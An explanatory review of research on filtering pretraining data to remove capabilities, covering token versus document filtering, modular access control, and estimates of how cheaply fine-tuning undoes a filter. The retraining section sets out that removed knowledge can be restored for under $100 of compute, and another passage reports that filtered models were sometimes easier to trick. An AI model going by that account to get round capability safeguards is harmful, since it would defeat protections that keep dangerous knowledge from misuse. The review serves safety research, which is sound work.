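Anthropic ran a similar experiment on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that filtering cut accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%, measured relative to chance, and preserved useful abilities. For example, if guessing gives 25% and the unfiltered model scores 55%, removing a third of that 30-point gap would leave the filtered model at 45%, still well above chance.

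### Removing words instead of documents

GPT-2 learned a little French from phrases scattered through English web pages. If models can learn from such fragments, a filter that removes whole documents has to discard a lot of harmless text to catch them all. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing only the relevant tokens.

They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in because models small enough for them to train have no dangerous abilities to measure. They aimed to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as biology. They used two methods. The first let the model see medical tokens as context but did not train it to predict them. The second, more thorough method also replaced each medical token with a blank marker.

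A keyword list is too crude for this, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. The researchers labelled examples with a sparse autoencoder, using about 600 of its features that respond to medical content. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and stood next to a medical token. They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels. It reads the text in both directions, so it can also use the words after "virus" to help determine which meaning is intended.

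Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and measured the effect as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = (computation used to train the filtered model) / (computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well)

For the largest model, removing tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000 times, compared with about 30 times for removing documents. Both figures grew with model size. The 7,000 figure is probably less precise, because it seems to require extending the trend to models smaller than any in the main series. In this kind of training, the amount of text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so computation grows with the square of model size, and the largest model used only about (1,800/61)² ≈ 870 times as much computation as the smallest.

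Other tests support the conclusion without relying on that trend. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other sciences or the humanities. When answering health questions in their own words, the models often wrote nonsense, such as that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". Some answers were fluent but completely wrong, which could be more dangerous to a patient than a refusal.

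### Refusing what the model does not know

A model that has never read about a dangerous subject might fail to recognise a question about it as one to refuse. Several studies of toxic language partly support this worry. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), removing toxic web pages from the training data lowered a model's performance on most kinds of question answering. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that toxic training text can even make a model easier to correct. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on clean web text plus text from 4chan, a forum with a lot of abusive content. As the share of 4chan text rose from 0% to 25%, the models got better at recognising toxic language but also produced more of it. When the researchers adjusted the models' internal activity to discourage toxicity, however, models trained with a moderate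 amount of 4chan text were less toxic than those trained with none.

Their explanation concerns how a network stores concepts. A network represents a concept roughly as a direction in its internal activity, and it has more concepts than independent directions, so some must overlap. Li and colleagues measured the overlap of concept i as

E_i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

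where each v is a direction of length 1. In a tiny artificial network, a concept that was rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap fell as it became more common. If toxicity overlaps with unrelated concepts, suppressing it damages them too. With more examples, the network can give it a more distinct direction that is easier to adjust.

Rathi and Radford got a different result with medicine. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The model trained without medical tokens refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and did not refuse ordinary requests notably more often. Document filtering worked badly, since the model trained that way refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

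The two researchers suggest that their models only had to distinguish words they had been trained on from words they hadn't. This wouldn't work for toxic language, because most of its words also appear in harmless sentences. Token filtering made one chosen subject unfamiliar, and the model could refuse questions on that basis, but it couldn't use unfamiliarity to identify the user's purpose. The filtered models were also worse than the unfiltered one at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who removed all of medicine would find it hard to make the model refuse questions about one branch and answer questions about another.

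O'Brien and colleagues offer a broader explanation that reconciles the findings. They suspect that filtering works against precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small share of documents, but not against tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with anything. They report that *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on text filtered for harmful content were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones, after both had learned to refuse. That result fits the distinction, but nobody has tested the distinction directly by filtering the same collection for both knowledge and tendencies.

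### Missing labels and removable parts

Any filter will miss some documents, and a large model may learn a lot from those few. Rathi and Radford added random errors to their labels and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but this somewhat weakens the model on other subjects. In their experiments, the effect was smaller for larger models, because they could learn those subjects from the remaining text.

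Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, keep text on an unwanted subject in the training data but control where the model stores what it learns from it. They reserve a small group of parameters for the subject. Text labelled as belonging to the subject updates only that group, which they set to zero after training. Unlabelled text on the subject can update any parameter, but in practice it mostly changes the reserved ones, apparently because they have already specialised in the subject.

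They tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove the model's knowledge of Spanish. As they left more of the Spanish stories unlabelled, filtering quickly lost its effect, while their method lost it more slowly. On Wikipedia, the method also gave a better balance between removing knowledge of biology and keeping other knowledge. It slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%.

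*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once. The model has a core that is always active and a small module for each restricted subject. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The operator can switch each module on or off, so four modules give 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model from one training run. Filtering would need a separate run for each version. With accurate labels, switching a module off worked about as well as filtering out its subject.

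With half the labels missing, the modular model limited learning of the restricted subjects better than filtering did. The filtered model predicted text on those subjects as well as a normal model does after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for the modular model. That is much less forgetting than Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold slowdown would suggest, but the two experiments used different subjects, amounts of text and labels.

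Roland and colleagues also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects widened with size, as Rathi and Radford had also found. This is probably because a small model improves on every subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from any text. A larger model has already learned that, and improves by learning facts and methods specific to the subject.

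The same paper describes two problems that could limit all these methods. Some dangerous abilities overlap so much with useful ones that separating them may be impossible. The researchers also don't know how later instruction tuning would affect the separation. General assistants go through this tuning, but the researchers measured success only by how well the models predicted text.

An operator that can switch abilities on for some users has to decide who gets them. A hospital may have good reason to use the virology module, and an impostor may claim to be a hospital. But the operator can check a customer's identity once, using evidence from outside the conversation, instead of trying to infer intentions from the wording of every request.

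### How much retraining undoes it

Filtering makes retraining harder but not impossible, so its value depends on how much harder. In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi tried to increase the difficulty by suppressing a subject during pre-training, again with medicine as the stand-in. They first removed the most medical documents, which contained 20% of the tokens. They then trained on the rest as usual, but after every 50 steps they added one step that lowered the probability the model assigned to the most medical of the removed documents.

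The table shows how many tokens of medical papers each model needed in fine-tuning to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Unlearning here means a standard method for suppressing a subject after pre-training.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
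| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

For the largest model, suppression multiplied the retraining needed by 20. It did some damage to the model's knowledge of biology, but less than token filtering or unlearning did at that size. Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used in pre-training. The advantage also faded sooner on medical exam questions, where the model with token filtering had caught up by the end of fine-tuning.

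These numbers are far smaller than the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, but the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a small model could predict medical papers as well as its unfiltered counterpart. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a larger model could answer questions on a narrower subject. A model can learn a field's style and vocabulary well before it learns the facts.

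Protein language models offer a test of data filtering outside ordinary language. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns to fill in missing letters. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. The models got worse at tasks involving viral proteins, and the decline was greater in larger models. Performance on other proteins stayed nearly the same. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins undid almost all of the filter's effect, for less than $80 in computing time even for the largest model.

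Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would also cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues agree that computation is cheap but think the text would be the main obstacle. The research collection they used for fine-tuning and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Most data on viral proteins is public, so that obstacle hardly exists for them. A filter therefore gives much more protection when the removed material is hard for an outsider to collect again than when anyone can download it.

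Filtering also does little to prevent harm that requires only ordinary abilities, such as writing a fraudulent letter or deleting a user's messages. Developers will not remove letter-writing from the training text, so detectors and limits on what an agent may do are still needed.

### The same methods as censorship

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI safety researchers are building tools that governments and companies can use to control information. The same methods that make a model ignorant of virology can make it ignorant of a massacre. Ball and Hackemann don't want the research to stop, since it prevents serious harm, but they think researchers should plan for this misuse.

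Ball and Hackemann describe Chinese developers who begin by removing politically unwelcome material from the training text and building lists of forbidden keywords, much as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology. The Communist Party's newspaper has produced a training collection of approved text. Censorship can also affect models whose developers never intended it. Some Western models avoid sensitive subjects when people write to them in simplified Chinese, which Ball and Hackemann attribute to the censored Chinese text available for training.

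Retraining a large model from scratch costs so much that few organisations could filter training data this way. A government that wants quick results can more easily train a model to refuse or put a filter in front of it. But users are less likely to notice that training data has been filtered. A refusal shows them that the model is withholding something, whereas a model with a gap in its knowledge may give a confident wrong answer, as Rathi and Radford's did about health. Filtering training data is attractive as a safeguard because its effects are hard to undo by retraining, but this would also make censored history harder to restore.

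The strongest reply is that the purpose and extent of filtering matter, and that removing a narrow technical subject differs from removing political facts. Outsiders can check a filter's purpose and extent only if developers publish what they remove. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training text, but none had said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result.
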